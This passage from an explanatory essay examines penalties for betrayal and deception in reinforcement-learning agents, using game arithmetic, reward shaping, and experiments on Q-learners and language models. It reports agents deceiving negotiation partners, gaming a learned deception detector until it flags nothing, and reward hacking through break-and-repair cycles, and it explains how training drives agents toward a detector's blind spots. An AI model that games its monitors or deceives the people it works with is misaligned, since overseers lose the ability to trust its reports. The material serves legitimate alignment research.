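Suppose an agent can decline to play and receive z instead, with no risk of a penalty. An honest agent with a cooperative partner earns R − fb on average, so it does better to withdraw if R − fb is less than z. With f = 0.1 and z = 2.5, this happens once b is above 5. With a hit rate of 0.7, the penalty must also be above 1.67 to deter betrayal. The workable range is therefore

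(T − R)/(q − f) < b < (R − z)/f, or about 1.67 < b < 5.

Below this range the agent betrays its partner, and above it the agent leaves the partner to manage alone.

With q and z unchanged, no penalty produces cooperation once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 0.23. At a rate of 0.25, for example, the penalty would have to exceed 2.22 to make honesty better than betrayal, but an honest agent prefers to withdraw when the penalty is above 2. When false alarms are this frequent, the designer has to improve the detector, make cooperation more rewarding or make withdrawal less attractive.

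False alarms also make agents less willing to cooperate with partners they do not know well. If any cooperative move can set off a false alarm, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability p earns 3p − 0.1b on average by cooperating. It prefers this to a guaranteed 2.5 only if p is above 0.9 when b is 2, or above about 0.97 when b is 4.

For the agent that could stay silent about the location of food, the range is empty even with a perfect detector. The agent withdraws by staying silent, so z is 3.5, which is higher than R at 3. No penalty on false messages can therefore make it tell the truth.

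### Repeated dealings

When agents expect to meet again, the partner's retaliation does part of the designer's work. Take the earlier partner that answers a first defection by defecting for ever, and suppose that the training system records every breach without false alarms. The penalty reduces the defector's reward only in the first round, from 4 to 4 − b, because it doesn't apply once the partner is defecting too. Steady cooperation therefore earns more than defection if

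3/(1 − γ) > 4 − b + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and collecting the terms in γ gives, for any b below 1,

γ > (T − b − R)/(T − b − P) = (1 − b)/(3 − b).

A penalty of 0.5 lowers the threshold for γ from 1/3 to 0.2, although it is too small to deter betrayal in a single round. At γ = 0.25, for example, cooperation is worth 4 in total, and defection is worth 4.33 without the penalty and 3.83 with it.

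Retaliation helps only if the partner notices the breach. Let d be the probability that it does. A defection gains the agent 1 − b immediately. With probability d, it also reduces the agent's reward from 3 to 1 in every later round, a loss worth 2γ/(1 − γ). The penalty must therefore satisfy

b > 1 − 2dγ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 the loss is 18, so the agent needs no penalty if its partner notices more than one breach in 18. At γ = 0.25 the loss is only 0.67, so the designer's penalty b must exceed 0.33 even if the partner notices every breach, and 0.67 if it notices half of them. If the partner notices nothing, b must exceed 1 at any γ. A penalty therefore adds most where interactions are brief or breaches would go unnoticed.

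Agents may fail to learn cooperation even when these inequalities allow it to last. Babes and colleagues paired two Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.9, far above the threshold of 1/3. Each learner saw only the moves of the previous round. Over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds each, the median reward near the end was 2.78 a round, close to the 3 of steady cooperation. But in a quarter of the runs the reward was about 1.5 or less, so many pairs spent much of their time in mutual defection.

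### Trust terms that cancel themselves out

Designers often add terms to a reward simply to help an agent learn faster, a practice called *reward shaping*. They usually want these terms to leave the best policy alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of terms that always do. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, and whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′ adds

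F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The score can be anything. It might be the agent's closeness to a goal, or its partner's trust in it.

To see why such a term cannot change the best policy, add up what the agent receives from it. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is less than 1 and the scores stay within fixed limits, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero as n grows. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's total reward changes by this same amount, so the best policy is still best, by the same margin.

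Ng and colleagues reached the result another way, which Klassen (2016) sets out in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They subtract Φ(s) from the equation for the long-run value of each action in state s, which gives the corresponding equation for the shaped problem. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

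This is a problem for a trust penalty. Suppose a designer sets Φ to ten times the partner's trust, with γ = 0.9. The partner always cooperates, perhaps because it has no alternative. Its trust starts at 1, and a single defection by the agent permanently reduces it to 0.

| | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward in each round | 3 | 4 |
| Trust term in the first round | 9 − 10 = −1 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
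| Trust term in each later round | −1 | 0 |
| Discounted total from the game | 30 | 40 |
| Discounted total from the trust term | −10 | −10 |
| **Overall total** | **20** | **30** |

The defector loses 10 at once. The cooperator loses 1 in every round for as long as it holds its partner's trust, and those losses also add up to 10. Betrayal is therefore still worth 10 more than cooperation, as it was before the designer added the term. Raising the weight from ten to a thousand would take 1,000 from each agent and leave the gap unchanged.

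The cancellation depends on the γ in the formula. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) points out that this must be the same discount factor that the agent learns with. If a designer leaves γ out and adds ten times the plain change in trust, the cooperator loses nothing, the defector still loses 10, and both finish with 30. Any weight above ten makes cooperation the better policy, so leaving out γ allows the penalty to deter betrayal.

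The simple penalty bB is not potential-based, because the agent never gets back the b it loses. Ng and colleagues showed that any added term that is not potential-based may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They meant this as a warning to people who use shaping to speed up learning, but a designer who wants to make a profitable betrayal unprofitable needs a term that changes the best policy. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on automatic reward shaping, states that in environments without chance events, two reward functions have the same best policies if they rank all possible courses of events in the same order. In such an environment, a penalty can affect what a fully trained agent does only if it moves some betrayal below some honest alternative in that ranking.

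Under the theorem's shaping rule, the best policy can still change if the interaction ends after a fixed number of rounds and the last state has a nonzero trust score, because the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) uses this leftover term to make a robot seek trust. The classical guarantee also requires the potential to stay fixed during training (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). If the designer retrains the model that estimates trust, the score the agent gained on entering a state may differ from the score it loses on leaving, so the two may not cancel. A similar mismatch can arise if the agent learns from stored rewards computed with an older trust model.

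A potential-based term does change the course of learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with such a term makes the same updates as a Q-learner without the term whose initial Q-values include the potential. A trust term of this kind therefore works like an initial belief that being trusted is valuable, which the agent revises as it learns how much reward trust brings.

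Babes and colleagues' experiments illustrate this in the prisoner's dilemma. They built a potential from a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. The potential of each state is the reward that two Pavlov players could expect from then on. With the payoffs above, γ = 0.9 and no random moves, the potential is 30 after a round in which the players made the same choice and 28 after any other. They gave a Q-learner these potentials as its initial estimates. Against a program that always cooperates, the shaped learner exploited its partner as thoroughly as an unshaped one did, with both earning a median reward of about 3.97 a round, near the maximum of 4.

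### Several agents learning together

When several agents learn at once, the aim is usually an equilibrium instead of a single best policy. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to this case. They fix the policies of all agents but one and compare that agent's options. A potential-based term changes the total for each option by the same −Φ(s₀), so the agent's best reply to the others stays the same. This holds for every agent, so the set of equilibria does not change. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) also proved the converse, that any added term that is not potential-based may alter the equilibria of some game.

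An added term can still change which equilibrium the agents learn, because it affects what one agent tries early on and therefore what all the others experience. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a small two-agent game. One agent first chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents gain 10 if they then choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky route and matching. Mismatching is not, because the first agent would do better by switching to the safe route.

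| Added term | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match on the risky route in 72% of cases |
| Potential favouring a match | To match in 100% of cases |
| Potential favouring a mismatch | To take the safe route, and never to match |
| Bonuses for a mismatch, not potential-based | To mismatch |

Each result came from 100 repetitions of 100,000 episodes. The badly chosen potential led the agents to a worse equilibrium but could not make them settle on mismatching. The plain bonuses could, because they made mismatching worthwhile.

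In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so a potential-based trust term cannot lead the agents to a better one. It could help when mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, either because the agents care enough about future rounds or because a penalty above 1 applies. Babes and colleagues found some support for this in the repeated game. When their shaped learner played an ordinary Q-learner, the median reward was almost the same as for two ordinary learners (2.79 against 2.78), but the lower quartile rose from 1.51 to 2.25. They warn that the benefit depends on learning rates. If the opponent learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to the opponent's current behaviour before it can lead the opponent towards cooperation.

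A designer might therefore combine the two, using a fixed penalty to create a cooperative equilibrium and a potential to help the agents find it. This is only an inference from the separate results. In both Devlin and Kudenko's game and the repeated dilemma, the good equilibrium existed without a penalty.

### Paying an agent to break and repair trust

A term that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy optimal. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward each time it rode towards the goal. Klassen gives a simplified version in which every step has a reward of −1 and every step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One step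 forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the cyclist can repeat the pair forever. With a potential that rises by 3 at each step towards the goal, the step back loses an additional 3, so the pair totals −2.

A bonus for gaining trust can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a partner copies the agent's last move, and its trust is 0.8 after the agent cooperates and 0.5 after the agent defects. The designer adds a bonus of ten times any rise in trust but no penalty for a fall, so the agent gets a bonus of 3 each time it cooperates after defecting. An agent that cooperates steadily never gets the bonus, because its partner's trust stays at 0.8.

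An agent can instead alternate between defecting and cooperating. It first defects on its cooperating partner and earns 4. In the next round the partner retaliates while the agent cooperates, so the agent earns 0 from the game but regains the partner's trust and collects the bonus. Then it defects again. The table compares discounted totals at γ = 0.9, with trust starting at 0.8 and the potential equal to ten times the partner's trust.

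| Trust term | Steady cooperation | Break and repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 21.1 |
| Bonus for rises only | 30 | 35.3 |
| Charge for falls only | 30 | 5.3 |
| Potential-based | 22 | 13.1 |

Without any trust term, the agent would do best to cooperate. With the bonus, it earns a higher return by betraying its partner every other round. The potential-based term lowers both policies' returns by 8, which removes the incentive to alternate but adds no deterrent. Penalizing only falls in trust does deter this betrayal, but it stops working once the partner's trust reaches zero, because trust can't fall any further.

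Designers may still want to reward repair, so that an agent has a reason to make amends after an honest mistake. In this example, breaking and repairing trust beats steady cooperation when 0.9x − y is greater than 1.7, where y is the penalty for a fall in trust and x is the bonus for the rise that follows. With no penalty, any bonus above about 1.9 makes it better for the agent to keep breaking and repairing trust. With a bonus of 3, a penalty of slightly more than 1 for each fall is enough to make steady cooperation better.

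## Do fixed penalties for betrayal make agents more cooperative?

In experiments, a fixed penalty usually stops an agent from committing the specific breach it penalizes. Whether the agent also becomes more cooperative depends on whether it still receives the game's payoffs and on how its partners behave.

### Training a language model with a penalty

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt contained the payoff table, both players' last moves, and the question of which action would earn the most points. To discourage the model from repeating what it had read about the dilemma, the researchers called the moves "action1" and "action2" and left out the game's name and any mention of cooperation. Each of the 1,000 training episodes consisted of a small batch of games and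 one update of the model.

The main opponent was *tit-for-tat*, a program that copies the other player's last move. The researchers compared four rewards, running each five times. Under all four, the model also lost 6 for any answer other than the two permitted actions.

| Reward | What the agent received | What it learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| **Game only** | Its own payoff | To defect nearly always |
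| **Penalty only** | −3 for defecting if its partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | Almost never to commit the breach, and to cooperate in general |
| **Game and penalty** | Its own payoff, minus 3 for the same breach | To avoid the breach, but to cooperate only about half the time |
| **Joint payoff** | The sum of both players' payoffs | To cooperate |

Only the "game and penalty" reward matches the usual formula for a trust penalty, r − bB. Its apparently weak result is what the payoffs predict for an agent that considers only the current round. If the partner cooperated last time, the penalty of 3 turns the usual gain of 1 from defecting into a loss of 2. If the partner defected, no penalty applies and the gain remains. The agent therefore does best to copy its partner's last move. Its tit-for-tat partner does the same, so the two players swap moves each round. Because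 each episode started from a random pair of moves, about half of all moves would be cooperative, even though the agent no longer defects after its partner cooperates.

The game-only result suggests that the agents learned in this short-sighted way. The agent learned to defect against tit-for-tat, even though steady defection soon earns only 1 a round and steady cooperation earns 3. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a penalty would combine with the threat of retaliation in an agent that plans ahead.

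The agent trained on the penalty alone cooperated more than its reward required. It tended to cooperate after its partner defected, even though it received 0 whether it cooperated or defected. But when Tennant and colleagues later tested the models with new names for the actions, the penalty-only models mostly defected after their partner did, although they still almost never defected against a partner that had cooperated.

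The researchers also trained pairs of models against each other. The game-only and penalty-only rewards gave similar results, and the models defected slightly more under the other two rewards.

One experiment tested whether a penalty can undo a selfish habit by training models on the game's payoffs for 500 episodes and then on the penalty alone for another 500. These models defected less than before but remained less cooperative than models trained on the penalty throughout, perhaps because they had only half as long to learn from it. The two groups played in much the same way in later tests, but some of the selfish training seems to have persisted. When a prompt mentioned a game and the partner's last move but gave no payoffs, the retrained models answered defection with defection more often than chance, whereas models trained only on the penalty answered cooperation with cooperation more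 often than chance.

### Transfer to other games

Tennant and colleagues next had the trained models play four other two-move games against an opponent that moved at random. They called the moves "action3" and "action4" so the models could not rely on the words they had learned. In every game, the penalty-only models kept to their rule and almost never defected after the opponent had cooperated.

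But the researchers scored the models by the rule used to train them, and defection doesn't mean the same thing in every game. In Stag Hunt, two players who cooperate earn 4 each, and a player who cooperates alone earns nothing. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players earn something only if they choose the same move, but each prefers a different move. Defective Coordination also requires matching moves, and pays each player 4 if both "defect" but only 1 if both "cooperate". The table shows what a partner that moves at random earns on average, calculated from the payoffs.

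| Game | Partner's average if the agent cooperates | Partner's average if the agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 1 | 1.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 0.5 | 2 |

In the last two games, obeying the rule leaves an agent's partner worse off. The penalty-only models still obeyed it, so a pattern of moves carried over rather than any concern for the partner's reward. The joint-payoff models made a similar mistake by cooperating in nearly every round of every game, even in Defective Coordination, where mutual defection gives the highest total.

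Further tests showed that the models' behaviour depended closely on the form of the prompt. When the researchers restored the original action names but swapped their meanings, the selfish models appeared moral and the penalised models appeared worse, because each kept choosing the word it had learned to choose. Reversing the order of both the rows and the columns in the payoff table had a similar effect. Describing the payoffs in sentences made little difference. When the prompt described two flatmates who could each clean or wait for the other to do it, the models chose almost at random, although the penalised models still leaned towards cleaning.

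The paper's sample prompts contain another possible cue. In the prompts for all four new games, the previous round's score is listed as 4 points to 0, which is correct for the prisoner's dilemma but wrong for the game being played. If the tests used these prompts as printed, the new games looked more like the training game than they should have.

Tennant and colleagues also tried instructing the untrained model to act morally. It failed to give valid answers, as it had without the instruction, so the experiment can't show whether training on a penalty works better than giving an instruction.

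### Selfish partners

The penalty originated in an earlier study with much simpler learners. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) paired Q-learning agents for 10,000 rounds and repeated each pairing 100 times. The penalised agent received −5 for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. It received none of the game's payoffs.

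The other agents had different rewards. A selfish agent earned its own payoff, a joint-payoff agent earned the sum of both payoffs, and a "kindness" agent earned 5 each time it cooperated. An equality agent earned more the closer the two payoffs were. A mixed agent combined the equality and kindness rewards.

The agents played three games. The Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, another name for Chicken, an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator but does badly if both players defect. In Stag Hunt, an agent gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator but may defect in case its partner does.

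| Pairing | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Penalised and selfish** | Selfish agent exploits the other in 100% of runs | Exploitation in about 56%, mutual cooperation in over 40% | Mutual cooperation in over 55%, exploitation in up to 43% |
| **Penalised and penalised** | Mutual cooperation in 100% | Mutual cooperation in 100% | Mutual cooperation in 100% |
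| **Equality and selfish** | Mutual defection in 100% | Mutual cooperation in 34% | Mutual cooperation in 45%, mutual defection in 42% |
| **Equality and equality** | Mutual defection in 50% | Mutual defection in 40% | Mutual defection in 48% |
| **Selfish and selfish** | Mutual defection | Mutual cooperation in 21% | Mutual defection in 36% |

The penalised agent also cooperated in every run with the joint-payoff, kindness and mixed agents. Against a selfish partner, these three fared much as the penalised agent did, cooperating in every run of the prisoner's dilemma while the partner defected. The equality agent protected itself from the selfish partner, but the result was mutual defection. It also exploited the more cooperative agents in 15–20% of prisoner's dilemma runs, though Tennant and colleagues found that this faded with longer training.

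The penalty does not explain why the penalised agent let itself be exploited. Once its partner defects in every round, the agent can defect without penalty, because the penalty applies only when the partner has just cooperated. Cooperating and defecting then both earn the agent 0. Its Q-value estimates also start at 0, so the estimates for the two actions after a partner's defection stay exactly equal throughout training, and the agent's choice depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program chose at random between equal estimates, the agent would defect against a persistent defector about half the time.

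An agent that also earned the game's payoffs would have a reason to defend itself against a constant defector. In this version of the dilemma, it would earn 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, with no penalty in either case. The pair would then end up in mutual defection, which remains a second equilibrium despite the penalty. Removing the payoffs makes the agent more cooperative, but only because it no longer loses anything when others exploit it.

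### Choosing whom to trust

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, found that penalised agents chose defectors when they could select their partners. Partner choice might be expected to help because it lets cooperators avoid defectors.

Each of their populations had 16 agents, with eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types. The nine types were a selfish agent, four prosocial types and four antisocial types with the opposite rewards, such as an aggressive agent that earned a bonus for every defection. In every episode, each agent saw the last moves of all the others and picked a partner, and the pair played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. The penalised agents again received −5 for defecting on a partner that had cooperated in its last game, and nothing else.

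When penalised agents were in the majority, they quickly learned to cooperate almost all the time. They also learned to choose partners that defected, especially the aggressive agents and those rewarded for lowering the joint payoff, and these partners consistently exploited them. A penalised agent's safest choice is a partner whose last move was a defection, because the agent cannot break its rule with that partner.

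Each agent chose its move at random 5% of the time, which helps explain why this mattered even after the agent had learned to cooperate. A penalised agent that meant to cooperate would still defect in about one game in 40. These accidents reduced its reward by an average of 5/40, or 0.125, per game with a partner that had cooperated, but not with one that had defected. The difference is small, but the agent had no other reason to prefer either partner, since its reward didn't include the payoffs it was losing.

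The penalised agents earned the lowest game payoffs of any type and reduced cooperation across the population. About 60% of moves were cooperative when penalised agents were the majority, compared with about 70% when most agents had the joint-payoff or kindness reward. Tennant and colleagues warn that introducing such agents risks promoting antisocial ones, because nobody penalises the exploiters and their victims keep playing with them.

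Reducing the penalty did not change the overall results. This is unsurprising, because without game payoffs any penalty above zero makes the breach the worse option. The size of the penalty b matters only when the agent has something to gain from the breach.

In most of the populations, selfish agents learned to defect most of the time. They cooperated most, nearly 40% of the time, where equality agents were in the majority. The equality agents cooperated only about 40% of the time. An agent that cooperates with everyone gives a selfish partner little reason to change, so a penalty that makes one agent more trustworthy may not improve how the agents around it behave.

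### From two moves to many

The three studies by Tennant and colleagues show that a penalty can remove a breach when the breach is a single, visible move. The rule depends only on the agent's move and its partner's last one. The training system records both without error, and the agent observes its partner's last move, so it always has the information it needs to obey. Matrix games like these are useful for checking the arithmetic of a penalty and for finding side effects such as the preference for defecting partners. They cannot show whether a penalty would prevent hidden betrayal, because an agent in these games cannot conceal a defection, send a misleading message or do a job badly on purpose.

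Even in simple games, how much an agent cooperates in one poorly predicts how much it will cooperate in another. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that every language model it tested cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. One suggested explanation is that the public goods game allows partial contributions, whereas the prisoner's dilemma forces a choice between full cooperation and none.

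Older research used games in which cooperation takes many steps. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested groups of five agents in two such games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, the river started so dirty that no apples could grow until someone cleaned it. In Harvest, agents had to leave some apples unpicked so that more could grow. Each apple was worth 1. Each agent saw only the area around it and had eight to ten actions, including a beam that fined other agents. Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game.

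Hughes and colleagues added the two inequality penalties described earlier, one for having more than others and one for having less. The penalties had different effects in the two games.

| Added term | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalty for having more** | Clear rise in cooperation | Small improvement when all five agents had it |
| **Penalty for having less** | No improvement in cooperation | Larger improvement, even when only one agent in five had it |

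The penalty for having more than others acts directly on free-riders. An agent that eats apples while others clean gets ahead of them and starts to lose reward long before the river is dirty enough to stop the apples growing. The penalty for having less works by leading agents to fine those ahead of them, and in Harvest a single agent with this penalty can restrain the whole group. This failed in Cleanup, possibly because the river is some distance from the apples, so a cleaner would have to leave the river to fine a free-rider.

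Hughes and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to timing. In both games, the selfish action is rewarded immediately and the damage comes later, so agents struggle to learn that the two are connected. The inequality terms give the agent an earlier signal of the damage. The researchers tested this explanation by delaying these terms in some versions.

The best weights were 0.05 for having more than others and 5 for having less. An agent whose running total is 10 apples above everyone else's loses half an apple's worth of reward at every step while the lead lasts, and an agent 10 apples behind everyone else loses 50 apples' worth per step. The weight on having more can be small because the penalty recurs, whereas a one-off penalty has to exceed the whole gain from the breach.

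These results are encouraging for situations where no single act counts as the breach. However, the agents learned to avoid unequal earnings, which is only a rough substitute for keeping a partner's trust. The penalty for having more than others also worked only if enough agents in the group had it. Equal earnings can also be the wrong target when agents differ in ability or opportunity, a problem that *Fairness over Equality* (2026) addresses.

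### Penalising deception in conversation

In conversation, an agent has an almost unlimited choice of actions, and nobody can identify a breach directly from the record. The house-selling experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues tested a penalty under these conditions. The penalty was based on belief misalignment, their measure of how far the seller had misled the buyer. The training system calculated the penalty at the end of the conversation so that it would also cover impressions built up over several remarks.

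Training on the penalty alone, with no reward for persuading the buyer to view the house, reduced belief misalignment the most. The researchers also tried other training methods and simple instructions to be truthful. All the trained versions in the table started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the first row.

| Model and training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no further training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
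| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, task reward and penalty | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| KTO, penalty only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| REINFORCE, penalty only | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, penalty only | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |

KTO, REINFORCE and PPO are algorithms for training a model on a reward. Abdulhai and colleagues report that PPO reduced deception by 77.6% compared with the standard instruction-tuned model. The reduction is about 74% compared with the model they started training from.

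The seller seems to have become less persuasive with the penalty, but some of that loss may come from the training procedure and not from greater honesty. The task reward fell just as far when the researchers trained the model with KTO to maximise that reward alone. Scores also varied widely between conversations, with standard deviations of 0.2 or more for most of the task rewards. Supervised training on filtered dialogues reduced misalignment to 0.25 with no loss of task reward, so a designer who can accept a smaller reduction in misalignment may not need the penalty.

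Instructions to be truthful had mixed results. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.75 with the instruction and 0.67 without it, so the instruction did not make it less misleading.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested the penalty only on the house-selling task, although they had also measured deception in nutrition advice, charity fundraising and bargaining. They found that standard instruction tuning reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's misalignment from 0.44 to 0.13 when it gave nutrition advice, but increased it when the model was selling a house. A penalty that makes a model a more honest seller could likewise have a different effect when the model bargains or asks for donations.

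## What happens when a learned detector decides what is penalised?

When no simple formula identifies every breach, a designer can use examples of honest and dishonest conduct to train a *classifier*, a program that estimates how likely a new action is to be a breach. The agent then loses reward in proportion to that estimate. The method fails if the agent learns to lower the estimate without becoming more trustworthy.

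### Alice and Bob

Pittaras tried the method on the observer–gatherer game from the AI Safety Camp project. Two agents, Alice and Bob, direct each other to food, and each searches one tile of its own five-tile grid per round. Before each round, the program randomly redistributes uneaten food between the grids, so food that Bob misses may end up on Alice's grid. An agent's hunger, h, rises by 0.15 when it finds nothing. Hunger garbles the agent's messages, because the program adds a random amount between −h and h to each number in them.

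Pittaras programmed Bob to always tell the truth. Each of Bob's messages contains five numbers, one for each tile. The tile with food gets the food's value, between 0 and 1, and the others get 0.

Under these settings, the first few lies carry little penalty. Suppose there is one item on Alice's grid, and Alice searches the tile with the highest number in Bob's message. After Bob has missed one meal, the noise can lower the item's number by at most 0.15 and raise another tile's number by at most 0.15, so it can hide the item only if the item is worth less than 0.3. Bob has to miss four meals in a row before the noise can hide the item regardless of its value.

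Alice started with no knowledge of the game. Over 100,000 training steps, its measured betrayal rose, its honesty fell, and it came to earn more reward per step than Bob, whose reward also rose, but more slowly. Both agents became less hungry, which Pittaras takes as a sign that both were getting better at sending true locations. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with Alice's rising betrayal.

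Part of the difficulty may lie in how Pittaras labelled betrayals. Pittaras took the highest number in Alice's intended message, before hunger garbles it, and counted a betrayal if Bob's grid had no food on that tile. This assumes that every message is written in Bob's code, which Alice has not yet learned when training begins. If Bob's grid holds one food item, a random message points to an empty tile, and so counts as a betrayal, 80% of the time. If all the food is on Alice's grid, every message counts as a betrayal. The rise in the betrayal rate during training is better evidence of learned deception than the rate itself, but Pittaras does not report how often random messages would have met the definition.

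Pittaras then ran the trained agent for 500 episodes and recorded 33 features of its play, such as hunger, rewards and messages sent. Pittaras trained a small neural network on the resulting 4,982 rows to predict the betrayal label. The network reached a macro F1 score of 68.35%, compared with 49.36% for a probabilistic baseline. An F1 score combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its reports that are correct, and macro F1 averages the scores for betrayals and honest messages with equal weight.

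The detector's hit rate q and false-alarm rate f cannot be calculated from the score alone. If betrayals and honest messages were equally common and the errors were evenly split between them, q would be about 0.68 and f about 0.32. In the prisoner's dilemma, (q − f)b must exceed 1, so with those rates a penalty b of about 2.8 would be enough if applying it did not change the error rates.

When Pittaras used the detector's estimate to set a penalty during training, agents appeared to game the detector until it detected almost no betrayal. Pittaras concluded that the 33 features probably failed to capture deception precisely.

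The paper reports that the agent gamed the detector, but it doesn't give figures for how much betrayal remained according to the original label. An honest agent would also produce a score near zero, so the score alone can't show gaming. The simulation records every message and food location, so comparing the original label's results with and without the penalty would settle whether the agent gamed the detector or became honest. Pittaras presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop on machine-learning safety, and the paper calls its experiments preliminary.

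### How training finds a detector's errors

A detector learns from a fixed set of examples, but the agent's behaviour changes once the penalty applies. Even if the agent doesn't know that a detector exists, reinforcement learning makes any rewarded behaviour more common, including behaviour that is rewarded only because the detector missed it.

Suppose a detector catches every breach except one kind, which makes up 2% of the breaches in its training data, so its hit rate is 98%. Suppose also that each stage of training makes the missed kind 1.5 times as common relative to the others. It then accounts for 54% of breaches after 10 stages and 98.5% after 20, so the hit rate falls to 46% and then to 1.5%. A test on the original data would still give 98%.

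Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study the general problem of training on a *proxy*, a reward that stands in for the one the designer has in mind. Let J₁(π) be the long-run reward of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its long-run reward under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

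If no such policies exist, an agent can never raise its proxy reward while lowering its true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the designer rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the proxy reward is still safe, because a set of rooms that scores higher is never worth less to the owner. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 2).

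Safety is much harder to achieve when a policy can choose at random, as a learning agent's usually does. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with a partner that always cooperates, and each flagged message carries a penalty of 3. Before any penalty, the agent earns 3 by being honest and 4 by telling an outright lie or a half-truth. The designer wants to penalise every breach, but the detector catches only 90% of outright lies and 60% of half-truths, and it also flags 10% of honest messages.

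| Policy | Reward if every breach is penalised | Reward with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Always honest** | 3 | 2.7 |
| **Always half-truths** | 1 | 2.2 |
| **Always lies** | 1 | 1.3 |
| **Honest half the time, otherwise lies** | 2 | 2.0 |

The first three policies never rank in opposite orders in the two columns, but the mixed policy and constant half-truths do. The mixed policy scores 2 against 1 for constant half-truths in the designer's column, and 2.0 against 2.2 in the detector's. Under the detector, an agent that switched from the mixed policy to constant half-truths would gain reward while becoming less trustworthy.

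Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if either the proxy or the true reward is the same for every policy, or if both rank all policies identically. The same is true when considering only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. If the designer limits the agent to a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies always exist.

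The theorem means that an agent can raise its proxy reward while lowering its true reward, but it won't necessarily do so. In the table, honesty earns the most in both columns, so an agent that trained for long enough could go through a phase of half-truths and still end up honest. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find this definition too strict to identify useful proxies. They start from a *base policy*, such as the agent's behaviour before training, and call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on what the base policy does. Reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. They prove that

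G ≥ (1/r) × (G′ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

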